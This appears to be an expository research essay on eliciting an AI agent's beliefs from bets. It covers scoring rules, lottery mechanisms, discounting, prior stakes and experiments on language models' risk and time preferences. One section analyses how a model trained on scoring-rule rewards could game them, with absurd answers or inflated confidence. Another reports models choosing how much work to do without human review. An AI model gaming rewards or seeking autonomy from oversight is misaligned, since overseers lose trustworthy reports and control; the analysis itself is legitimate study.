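The argument that bets can't identify beliefs has four premises:

1. The observer's only evidence is the agent's choices among bets.
2. The agent can't affect whether the event happens.
3. Credence influences those choices only when multiplied by the value of the payoff.
4. The value of the payoff may differ between outcomes by any factor.

If all four premises are true, changing the credence and adjusting the values to compensate leaves every choice the same, so any credence above 0 and below 1 fits the agent's bets. Each of the usual remedies drops one of these premises.

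The no-stakes condition, Ross's transition independence and Savage's reply to Aumann all rule out values that differ by an arbitrary factor. Savage proposed describing outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation failed" and "$50 and the operation succeeded" count as different consequences, each with a fixed utility. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation succeeded" even if the operation fails.

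Sometimes the observer can't see the agent's stake. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) presents two kinds of procedure for such cases. One elicits the agent's credence without measuring the stake, but it relies on utility being bounded, and logarithmic utility is unbounded. The other first infers the hidden stake from the agent's earlier choices.

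The example agent shows how an inference from choices could work. Suppose the observer knows that it has logarithmic utility and 1,000 dollars, but not that it will get a bonus. The agent spends 200 dollars on YES at 60 cents and 400 dollars at 50 cents, each time starting without any contracts. Read as ordinary Kelly stakes, these bets imply credences of 0.68 and 0.70. With a fixed bonus, this apparent credence falls in a straight line as the price rises:

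apparent credence = credence − (1 − credence) × price × bonus / wealth.

Extending the line back to a price of zero gives the true credence, 0.80, and its slope gives a bonus of $1,000. This works because the bonus is in money and the observer knows the shape of the utility function. It wouldn't work for Mr Smith, who would lose his enjoyment of money rather than money.

**Using evidence other than bets.** Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed also asking what the agent would prefer if the events had stated probabilities. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, showed that this method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the answer depends on which probabilities are stated, and that choice is arbitrary. A method that Karni and Schmeidler designed in 1981 does guarantee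 a unique answer.

An observer could separately measure how much the agent values money in each outcome, then divide the ratio of those values out of its betting odds. To do this, the observer could ask the example agent to imagine that a fair coin will decide the event, and to choose between a small prize if it happens and another if it doesn't. If the agent is indifferent between two cents if the event happens and one cent if it doesn't, a dollar is worth half as much to it when the event happens. Its real bets have odds of 2, and dividing 2 by one half gives odds of 4, or a credence of 0.80.

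The agent never has to act on these hypothetical preferences. The full method also requires it to compare prospects in which the events have different probabilities. Baccelli points out that no real choice matches such a comparison, since an agent always chooses with one set of beliefs, but he argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Even then, if an agent would be completely indifferent to money after some event, the observer cannot tell how likely the agent thinks that event is.

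**Letting the agent affect the event.** Suppose the agent can do something that it thinks would raise the chance of the event by one percentage point. The benefit is 0.01 times the difference in utility between the event happening and not happening, whatever the starting probability. So how much the agent will give up to take this action is evidence about its values that doesn't depend on its credence. The economist Jacques Drèze developed this approach, and Karni later extended it. But an agent that can affect the event also has a reason to cheat. Drèze's example is an archer who can win a bet on missing the target by missing on purpose. The approach doesn't work for events the agent can't affect, such as the result of Mrs Smith's operation.

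Some decision theorists accept the conclusion and try to predict only what the agent will do, which they can do from the products of credence and value. That might satisfy someone who wants to forecast an AI agent's trades, but not someone who wants to know what it believes. The argument also doesn't show that the agent has no definite credence. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions of an agent can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent.

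### Prior stakes of an AI agent

The simplest prior stake is a portfolio. An agent that already owns 1,000 YES contracts is in the same position as the agent with the bonus, and the observer can read its holdings from its account. Contracts on related events are prior stakes too. An agent with a large bet on a party winning the presidency will probably be richer if that party wins the Senate, so it will pay less for a contract on the party winning the Senate.

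A user's interests can create a stake that doesn't appear in the agent's trading account. Suppose an agent trades with 1,000 dollars for a user who has 100,000 dollars in total and would lose half of it if a new tariff passed. If the agent maximises the expected logarithm of the user's wealth and has a credence of 0.80 that the tariff will pass, it will pay up to 89 cents for YES. If it is instructed only to maximise the account's expected value, it will pay up to 80 cents. The observer therefore needs to know both the agent's instructions and the user's finances.

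An agent's task can also make money more useful in one outcome. Suppose an agent is organising an outdoor concert on a fixed budget, and would have to hire tents if it rained. It thinks rain is 20% likely, but an extra dollar would help the concert three times as much if it rained. It will pay up to about 43 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it rains.

Outcomes that a model's training has led it to favour are harder to deal with. A model that simply prefers one candidate to win has no reason to bet differently, just like the football fan whose enjoyment of money doesn't depend on the result. Its bets change if it thinks its winnings would do more good under one candidate, or if it dislikes profiting from the other's victory. Neither motive appears in the model's account or instructions, and a fixed difference in how much it values money depending on who wins can't be detected from its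 bets.

An evaluator can remove some of these stakes by giving another copy of the model the same evidence but no portfolio, user or task. The copy is then like the spectators who predicted a game without playing it. If it pays a different price for the same contract, the original's stake may be the reason. But the copy had the same training, so if that training made the model favour some outcomes, the bets of both would be distorted in the same way.

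## Which elicitation methods remove the distortions?

An observer who only watches an agent trade has to correct for the distortions afterwards, but one who can set the terms of the bet may be able to avoid them. Economists and statisticians have devised payment rules under which an agent does best to report its actual credence. The agent puts up no money of its own, so fees, spreads and the need for cash don't distort its report, though delay, risk aversion and prior stakes still can.

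### Scoring rules

A scoring rule pays an agent according to the probability it reports and whether the event then happens. A rule is proper if an agent that maximises its expected score does best by reporting its credence. The best-known example is the quadratic scoring rule. For a report of r, the score is

1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens,

1 − r² if it doesn't.

This is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast. If the agent's credence is p, its expected score is

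p × (1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − r²) = 1 − p × (1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is the squared distance between the report and the credence. The agent therefore does best to set r equal to p. If the score is in dollars, the example agent, whose credence is 0.80, faces these payments:

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment at a credence of 0.80 |
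|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 cents | 0 cents | 80 cents |
| 0.9 | 99 cents | 19 cents | 83 cents |
| 0.8 | 96 cents | 36 cents | 84 cents |
| 0.7 | 91 cents | 51 cents | 83 cents |
| 0.6 | 84 cents | 64 cents | 80 cents |
| 0.5 | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |

Honesty pays best, but not by much. Reporting 0.70 costs the agent only a cent on average.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. Andersen and colleagues trace it to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good. The expected score changes with the report r at a rate of p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero when r equals the credence p, so this rule is proper too. The scores are never positive, so an experimenter who pays them in money has to add a fixed sum.

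The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most near 0 and 1. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that reports 0.89 when its credence is 0.99 loses 0.01 in expected score, the same as if it reported 0.70 instead of 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, it loses 0.081 in the first case and 0.026 in the second. The logarithmic rule is therefore better at separating near-certainty from mere confidence. But it has no lowest score, so an agent that reports 0 for an event that happens would owe an infinite sum.

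Some simple rules aren't proper. For a report of r, the linear rule pays r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't. Andersen and colleagues note that experimenters like this rule because it is easy to explain. An agent that cares only about its average payoff will report 1 at any credence above one half. At a credence of 0.80, reporting 1 earns an average of 80 cents, while reporting 0.80 honestly earns 68 cents.

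Whether a payment rule encourages honesty also depends on the agent's utility function. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would report honestly under the linear rule, because it values r dollars at ln r, which makes the linear rule equivalent to the logarithmic rule in terms of utility.

### Risk aversion and the pull towards 50%

Now suppose the rule is quadratic and pays in dollars, and the agent has square-root utility and owns nothing else. It chooses r to maximise

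0.80 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.20 × √(1 − r²),

and its best report is 0.74. A report of 0.50 would guarantee 75 cents, so a risk-averse agent gives up some of its average payment to move closer to that safe option.

The earlier formula for converting stakes to credences also works for reports, with the odds of the report replacing the odds of the price. A report of 0.737 pays 93 cents if the event happens and 46 cents if it doesn't, so the wealth ratio is 2.04. Gamma is 0.5 here, so we take the square root of that ratio, which is 1.43. Multiplying this by the odds of the report, 2.80, gives odds of 4, or a credence of 0.80.

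As with bets, smaller payments shrink the distortion. An agent with 1,000 dollars and logarithmic utility would report 0.7999 if the score were in dollars and 0.75 if it were in thousands of dollars. But smaller payments also give the agent less reason to be careful. Andersen and colleagues consider weak incentives the main practical problem with this family of methods, and conclude that precise answers need substantial payoffs.

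They also argue that risk aversion can distort reports without producing a cluster at exactly 50%, because only extreme risk aversion would move a report that far. The agent with square-root utility, for example, would report an unremarkable 0.67 when its credence was 0.72. Some experimenters had found no cluster at 50% and inferred that risk aversion wasn't affecting their results.

An observer who knows the agent's utility function can adjust the payment to correct for it. If the agent with square-root utility receives the square of its score in dollars, its utility equals the score and it reports 0.80. However, the observer seldom knows the function.

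### Correcting reports with known chances

*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) proposes keeping the quadratic rule and correcting the reports. The agent first reports on events whose chances it knows. The observer records how far each report is from the known chance and uses these differences to correct later reports. If the agent reports 0.74 for an event with a known 80% chance, a report of 0.74 on an election implies a credence of 0.80.

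The observer doesn't need to know why the agent shades its reports, because the record already includes the effects of utility, probability weighting and rounding. The method assumes only that the agent shades a report about an uncertain event exactly as it would shade one about an event whose chance it knows. That assumption fails for an agent that particularly dislikes betting when it doesn't know the chances. Such an agent would shade its report on the election more than its report on the dice, and the correction would undo only part of the shading.

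The correction also fails where several credences lead to the same report. In the experiment by Offerman and colleagues, 93 people reported 50% for known chances 15.3% of the time, when the correct rate was 5%. Loss aversion could explain this. If an agent treats the guaranteed 75 cents as its starting point and weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, it will report 0.50 at any credence between 0.31 and 0.69. An observer can then infer only that the credence is in that range.

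Andersen and colleagues point out that the same person must do both tasks, with the same incentives. Their own method, which estimates beliefs and risk attitudes jointly, doesn't require this. The requirement is easier to meet with a language model, since an evaluator can put hundreds of known-chance questions to fresh copies of it. The evaluator still has to check that the model believes the stated chances.

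### Paying in chances of a prize

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) removes the effect of curved utility by paying the agent in chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent wins if the squared error of its report is smaller than that number. If the agent reports 0.80, the squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so its chance of winning is 96% or 36%. These percentages match the quadratic scores in the table, which are in cents.

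The only possible payoffs are the prize and nothing, so an agent that maximises expected utility will seek the highest overall chance of winning, whatever the shape of its utility curve between the two. The agent with square-root utility will report 0.80 whether the prize is $8 or $8 million. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed paying in chances of winning in 1961, before the method had its name, and Savage discussed the idea in 1971.

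The method requires the agent to combine its credence with the chances correctly. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.80 and a weighting function that squares probabilities. If it calculates its overall chance of winning and then squares that, it still does best to report 0.80, because a higher chance always has a higher square. But if it squares its credence before considering the lotteries, and then averages its chances of winning if the event does and doesn't happen with weights of 0.64 and 0.36, it will report 0.64. Healy and Kagel prove in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat* that an agent must combine its credence and the chances in the standard way for every rescaled version of the binarized rule to reward honesty.

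Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under their rule than under the quadratic rule paid in money. Each participant used both rules, but Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each participant used only one. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that paying in chances made people respond to the quadratic rule as if their utility were linear. But *A penny for your thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), lists a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which binary lotteries did even worse than money at producing risk-neutral behaviour.

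### Matching the event against a lottery

A matching mechanism, such as the one Karni published in 2009, finds the known chance of winning a prize that the agent values as much as a bet on the event. In Andersen and colleagues' description of this type of mechanism, the agent reports a probability r, and the experimenter then draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, the agent gets a bet that pays the prize if the event happens. If z is higher than r, it gets a lottery that pays the same prize with probability z.

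An honest report always gives the agent the option it prefers. Suppose the example agent reports 0.74 instead of 0.80. This makes no difference unless z falls between the two numbers. If z is 0.77, the agent gets a lottery with a 77% chance, although it would prefer the bet on the event. If it reports 0.90 and z is 0.85, it gets the bet, although it would prefer the lottery.

Experimenters often present the mechanism as a list. Each row offers a choice between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The agent says where it would switch from betting on the event to taking the stated chance, and the experimenter pays out on one row chosen at random. In another version, a clock raises the chance until the agent stops it. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, a published experiment, compared the clock with a direct report,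 and the clock performed better according to Healy and Kagel.

The list requires weaker assumptions about the agent than the binarized rule does. The agent only has to prefer, overall, a set of choices that gives it what it wants on every row, and it doesn't have to average anything. Healy's *Explaining the BDM* states this as the condition that people never choose dominated gambles. As in the earlier comparison with random draws, probability weighting causes no distortion if the agent weights its own credences and stated chances in the same way.

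Matching's drawback is that it gives the agent a weaker incentive to report its credence accurately. An agent with a credence of p that reports r lowers its chance of the prize by (r − p)² under the binarized rule but only half as much under matching. Under matching, reporting 0.70 instead of 0.80 lowers that chance by half a percentage point, an average loss of 4 cents for an $8 prize.

### An experiment in which incentives made reports worse

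Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, they told University of Pittsburgh students the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them for the probability that the urn was red. They told all the students that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning an $8 prize. One group of 60 also saw exactly how each possible report would affect their chances of winning, while another group of 60 did not.

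The students who saw the figures gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the stated chance wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Wrong answers from students who saw the figures fell between the stated chance and 50% more often than toward the nearer extreme.

A third group began without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. Its error rate rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Confusion about the question is unlikely to explain the increase, because the students answered correctly more often before they learned how the payments worked.

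The payments make a safer report tempting. Changing a report from 0.80 to 0.70 lowers a student's chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 points if the urn is blue, while the overall chance falls by only one point. The trade looks even better near certainty. Reporting 0.89 instead of 0.99 lowers the chance of winning from 99.99% to 98.79% in the likely case and raises it from 2% to 21% in the unlikely case.

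Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the errors, since students' choices between lotteries and sure sums didn't predict who made them. Giving students a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning reduced the error rate to 32.5% and removed the pull towards 50%. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the errors on chances other than 50% to failure to combine the chances, and another 37% to other features of the incentives.

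A follow-up experiment dropped the question about belief and offered 162 people only the pairs of lotteries. When the red lottery had a 20% chance of counting, half the participants picked a pair closer to the safe middle than the one with the highest overall chance of winning. About a fifth picked a pair farther from the middle.

The errors are large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which men had been more confident than women of winning a tournament. Without the figures, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well did, but with them the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance.

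### Replies to Danz and colleagues

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Because they used the same data, their report can't show whether the effect would appear with other people or a different screen display.

Healy and Kagel doubt that people distort their reports on purpose. They had students answer alone and in pairs, and they read the messages partners sent each other. On two easy questions, with correct answers of 60% and 50%, between 85% and 97% of individuals were correct under the binarized rule and the price list. Reports made without incentive figures were about as accurate. Of the 61 pairs that used the binarized rule, 16 experimented with its payoff calculator and 8 departed from a belief they had stated. With the price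 list, 3 pairs experimented and 3 departed from a stated belief.

This is weaker evidence against the pull towards 50% than it appears, because both correct answers were at or near 50%, whereas Danz and colleagues found the effect at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. Healy and Kagel also ran a version of the Pittsburgh experiment online, with about 100 people in each of five groups, and found that the results depended on the interface. The Pittsburgh students had clicked on a slider beside changing payoff figures, which may have made their answers inexact and distracted them from the question.

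Healy and Kagel argue on theoretical grounds that any proper rule, meaning one that rewards honesty, must make a safer report look tempting. If an agent's credence is 0.80, moving its report slightly towards 50% must gain four times as much in the unlikely case as it loses in the likely one. Otherwise, the agent would have a reason to move its report further in one direction. This trade seems to have attracted the Pittsburgh students.

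In their test of the linear rule, participants who believed the chance was 60% could have raised their chance of winning by reporting 100%, but about 90% of individuals, and every pair, reported 60%. People may therefore report honestly under a proper rule more because they dislike lying than because of the rule. A language model's honest reports could likewise come mostly from having learned to answer questions accurately. If it gives the same number under every payment rule, we learn no more from paying it than from asking it for a probability.

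Asking people for their beliefs can work as well as paying them for accurate answers. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes how Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two paid methods, the binarized rule and a matching mechanism, with unpaid questions. The paid methods have theoretical advantages but didn't always produce better data. Healy has suggested, in an abstract for a University of Queensland seminar, that people often don't form a precise belief.

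In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends explaining the price list in the instructions and showing only a box for the number on the decision screen. But Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision in return for stronger incentives. For example, an observer could let the agent choose between a prize if the event happens and a 50% chance of the same prize. If an agent with a credence of 0.80 chose wrongly, its chance of winning would fall from 80% to 50%. The observer learns only whether the agent's credence is above or below 0.50, but the agent has a good reason to choose correctly.

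### Payment dates

If every possible payment arrives on the same date, none of these methods requires the observer to know the agent's discount factor D. Under the quadratic rule, a one-year wait multiplies the value of both payments by D, so the expected value of every report falls by the same proportion and the best report doesn't change. The same holds for the chances of a prize and for both sides of a matching mechanism. With the known-chance correction, the practice questions should also pay on that date.

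An experimenter can easily break this condition by accident. For example, one who runs a matching mechanism on next year's election might draw the lottery today and pay its winners immediately. If D is 0.909, the example agent would then be as happy with a 72.7% chance of the prize now as with a bet on an event it considers 80% likely, so it would report 0.73. The experimenter can draw the lottery at any time, but must not pay the prize until the election.

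Events with a deadline pose the same difficulty. The earlier one-year contract could settle early only as YES. If a quadratic rule paid on the same schedule, the example agent would report 0.81. Paying every score at the deadline would bring the report back to 0.80.

Asking what cash sum the agent would accept now in place of the bet doesn't remove the discount, because the cash is paid immediately and the bet pays later. Paying everything on the same later date still leaves a weaker incentive to report accurately. With a five-year wait and a D of 0.62, the average cost of reporting 0.70 instead of 0.80 falls from 1 cent to about 0.6 cents in today's money.

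### Prior stakes

All these methods can fail if the agent already has a stake in the event. The agent from the previous section, which had 1,000 dollars and would receive another 1,000 if the event happened, would pay only 67 cents for a small contract. For a small prize, it also reports 0.67 under the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule, the binarized rule and a matching mechanism.

Paying the agent in chances of winning a prize doesn't help, because it removes only the distortion from the curvature of the agent's utility. The prize is still worth less to the agent in one outcome than in the other. The known-chance correction also fails, because no bonus depends on the practice questions. The agent therefore answers them accurately, and the observer concludes that there is nothing to correct.

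An observer who knows about the bonus can adjust the prize. If a winner gets $16 when the event happens and $8 when it doesn't, the two prizes are worth about the same to this agent, and it will report 0.80. In a matching mechanism, the lottery prize must vary with the event in the same way.

Contrary to the usual advice to keep stakes small, a much larger prize can reduce the distortion even if the observer doesn't know the size of the bonus. Under the binarized rule, this agent would report 0.70 for a prize of 1,000 dollars and 0.78 for a prize of a million, because the bonus hardly matters next to a million dollars. This effect depends on the logarithmic utility function. A larger prize wouldn't reduce the distortion for Mr Smith, because he would enjoy any sum half as much if his wife died.

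### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers can also train a language model with a scoring rule instead of using the rule to pay it. Ordinary training on text already uses the logarithmic rule. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. However, these probabilities are about which text comes next. If 30% of documents follow a certain phrase with a myth, the model scores best by giving the myth a probability of 30%, even if it represents the myth as false.

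A developer can train a model to report its confidence by having it answer a question and state the probability that its answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards outputs that earn more reward. This changes the model's behaviour whether or not it wants reward as a person wants money. Curved utility doesn't distort the reports as long as training aims to maximise average reward. But if the developer replaced each quadratic score with its square root, the best report at a credence of 0.80 would again be 0.74.

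There is a complication that forecasters of elections don't face, which is that the model chooses the answer it is scored on. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. With a quadratic score as the only reward, that answer and an honest report earn 0.76 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated probability of zero earns 1. The developer can prevent this by adding a point for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest report is then

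p + 1 − p × (1 − p) = 1 + p²,

which rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer it thinks most likely and to state its credence in it.

Adding a point for a correct answer isn't enough with the logarithmic rule. If the model truthfully reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. Below that threshold, the model would do better to give an absurd answer with a stated probability of zero, which earns zero. The quadratic rule has a similar flaw if its score counts for more than the point for a correct answer.

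Other rewards can distort the report as a prior stake does. Suppose human raters prefer confident answers, and this adds 0.10 × r to the reward. A model with a credence of 0.80 then does best to report 0.85. An unreliable grader has a similar effect. If it accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, the same model does best to report 0.82, the probability that the grader will accept the answer.

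Quadratic scoring gives little extra reward for fine distinctions in confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 70% on the rest earns an average score of 0.84 if it reports 0.80 for everything, and 0.85 if it reports 0.90 and 0.70 where they apply. Training might therefore leave the model reporting 0.80 for everything, even if its internal state distinguished the two kinds of question. Its reports would then match how often it was right overall but hide the difference between its credences on individual questions.

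## Do payoffs matter to a language model, and how does it treat delay and risk?

The corrections in earlier sections all rely on how the agent values money, such as its discount factor or its gamma. An experimenter can pay people real money and assume that they want it. A language model in a test usually bets imaginary money, and would have little use for real money. If the payoff doesn't matter to the model, its bets fail the last of the five conditions for reading a price as a credence.

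Models still respond to imaginary money, often in an orderly way. They choose more of it over less, and many prefer to get it sooner and with less risk. An observer can use these preferences to correct for delay and risk when inferring a model's credence from a bet, but only if the same preferences govern the bet. Whether they do depends on where the preferences come from.

### Four readings of a model's choice

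Suppose a model with a credence of 0.80 turns down a YES contract at 75 cents. There are at least four possible reasons:

1. It is following an instruction, such as to avoid losses.
2. It is acting for a user, and expects the user to dislike the risk.
3. It is imitating people, who often turn down such bets in the text it learned from.
4. It is pursuing something that training gave it, such as a preference of its own for safe outcomes.

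If the model is following an instruction, the observer can take the utility function from the prompt. Maresca's simulated traders, for example, were told to maximise their final wealth. If the model is acting for a user, the observer needs to know how rich and patient the model takes the user to be. If the model is imitating someone, its bets are harder to correct for, because they may not follow a single utility function. A model imitating a cautious investor might even use the credence it would expect such an investor to have. Only a preference that came from training would be the model's own, and it should appear even when the prompt mentions no user and sets no goal.

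*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's own attitudes to risk from those it adopts from its users. It warns that money is a poor way to find the model's own attitudes, because training data contain many reports of how people gamble with money in experiments, and models normally can't use money to get anything for themselves.

They therefore gave nine models choices over tokens that had no value outside the test. Each model chose between a fixed number of tokens and a coin flip that yielded ten on average, and the prompt named who would receive the tokens. The table shows the fixed number at which each of six models switched away from the coin flip. The fixed number rose one token at a time, so 9.5 indicates risk neutrality and lower numbers indicate risk aversion.

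| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The first five models were more cautious for a person than for themselves, which suggests that they were considering a user's likely wishes. The caution could also come from imitating people, who are often more careful with someone else's money than with their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and the three models not shown made no meaningful distinction between recipients and seem to have treated the question as arithmetic.

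Another test shows how a preference from training could look like an attitude to risk. Each model chose between two sets of rules for its work. One let it make a fixed number of decisions in every hundred without human review, and the other gave it an even chance of making 80 or 10. Claude Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, which averages 45. An observer who assumed it wanted as much autonomy as possible would call this extreme risk aversion. Opus said it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake, in which case it gave up nothing by choosing 14. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because 45 was more. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.

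### Does offering a payoff change what a model does?

Some users promise a model a tip in the hope of a better answer. *Prompting Science Report 3* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested tips and threats on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that neither generally had a significant effect on accuracy. Verbal offers also failed to improve performance in a test of 23 models. These results don't show that payoffs have no influence on models, because a model that already does its best on every question can't do better for a tip, even if the tip matters to it. A choice between two payoffs is a more direct test because the model is choosing the payoff itself.

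Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism in an artificially intelligent agent*, tried to make the payoffs real by paying OpenAI models in credits for OpenAI's services. When the models could choose their own payment from a range, only the most advanced one usually took the maximum, doing so in 92% of trials. When it could share its credits, the same model gave some away, and it gave more to other AI agents than to the experimenter or a charity.

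The credits were worth money to the experimenters but probably worth nothing to the model. It kept no memory between trials, so it could not detect that it had been paid. Its choices could equally have come from continuing a text that mentioned "payment" the way a person would.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether the kind of payoff matters by telling models that their tokens would determine another payoff. For an AI, more tokens meant either more computer processors or stronger steering of its future responses towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth 10 dollars. Compared with the same choice over plain tokens, choices changed reliably in 20 of 42 comparisons, and 18 of those changes were towards caution. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more cautious when steering was at stake than when processors were. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices didn't change.

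The description of a payoff can change a model's choices even though nobody delivers the payoff. The experiment can't establish whether the models wanted the processors or whether mentioning consequences made the question sound more serious. Either way, a gamma measured with plain tokens may be too low to correct a bet whose winnings buy something.

### Measured attitudes to delay

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured the patience of 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers varied the later sum, asked each question 20 times, and found the annual interest rate that best fitted the choices.

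The rates ran from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most were between 4% and 8%. The example agent, with its credence of 0.80, would pay up to 77 cents for a YES contract that settles in a year if it discounted at the lowest rate, and up to 72 cents at the highest. For a contract that settles in five years, those limits would be 66 and 47 cents.

The models' choices within the test were fairly consistent. Adding one of 36 names for the user made almost no difference, though a name is a small change to a prompt. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the rates. However, a single rate doesn't describe every wait equally well. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, with an overall rate of 11.3%, was especially impatient over one month. We would expect this if it treated waiting as a fixed nuisance, however long the wait. A nuisance worth 50 cents on 100 dollars looks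 like an annual rate of about 6% over a month, but only 0.1% over five years.

The models followed instructions about patience well. When told that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, the 15 models tested chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time. An operator may therefore be able to set an agent's discount factor instead of estimating it.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Its scoring assumes that

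value today = amount / (1 + k × days of delay),

where a higher k means less patience. For people, k is about 0.013. For the language models, it was three to eight times lower.

By that measure the models are patient, but much less so than in *EconEvals*. A dollar due in 180 days would be worth about 30 cents to a typical person in the questionnaire and 56 to 77 cents to the models. At the interest rates from *EconEvals*, it would be worth 95 to 98 cents. Some of this gap probably comes from the choice of models, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues' results include small ones and *EconEvals* tested large commercial ones. An observer who took D from the wrong test could be off by a factor of 1.7. Asking the models to reason before they answered made one with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

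Many small models don't have a meaningful discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered small open models choices such as 11 dollars today or 25 dollars in a week. An agent that discounts the future should demand a bigger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models didn't, and Qwen3-4B's fitted choices implied that it needed *less* compensation for a longer wait. Only the larger Qwen3-8B behaved as expected, and its discount rate changed when it could reason first.

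Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar divide between small and large models in a simpler test. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and told them when the outcome would be assessed. When the assessment was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. A version of Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and models from the Claude family, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

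Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, estimated patience from a longer decision. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. Accepting an offer fixes the wage for good. Suppose the benefit is 20 dollars a day, and each day's offer is equally likely to be 50 or 100 dollars. An agent whose discount factor from one day to the next is β is indifferent about an offer of 50 when

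50 = 20 × (1 − β) + 75 × β,

which makes β equal to 0.55. Turning down 50 dollars therefore shows that β is at least 0.55, and accepting it shows that β is at most 0.55.

Cook and colleagues ran this test on open models, most with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Nearly all of them accepted some offers *below* the unemployment benefit, which no amount of impatience can justify. Many also recognised the task as a standard economics problem, so they may have been reproducing a textbook answer. The prompt also told the model to maximise its lifetime income and gave its daily chance of dying, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would discount only for the chance of death. Any extra impatience would be either a mistake in carrying out the instruction or a preference that overrode it, and the accept-or-reject choices don't show which.

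### Measured attitudes to risk

Recent models often maximise the average payoff when the stakes are small. Mikaelson and colleagues offered successive OpenAI models a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which is as close to risk neutrality as the test could measure. Tak and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. The value it placed on money was close to linear, and it gave probabilities roughly their proper weight.

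Raising the stakes changed the results. Mikaelson and colleagues next used dollars, with gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average. They increased the average from 10 dollars to 10 million and recorded how much of it each model would give up for a sure payment. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The other four became more cautious as the stakes rose. The table also gives the gamma that would explain each figure if the gamble were all the wealth the model took into account:

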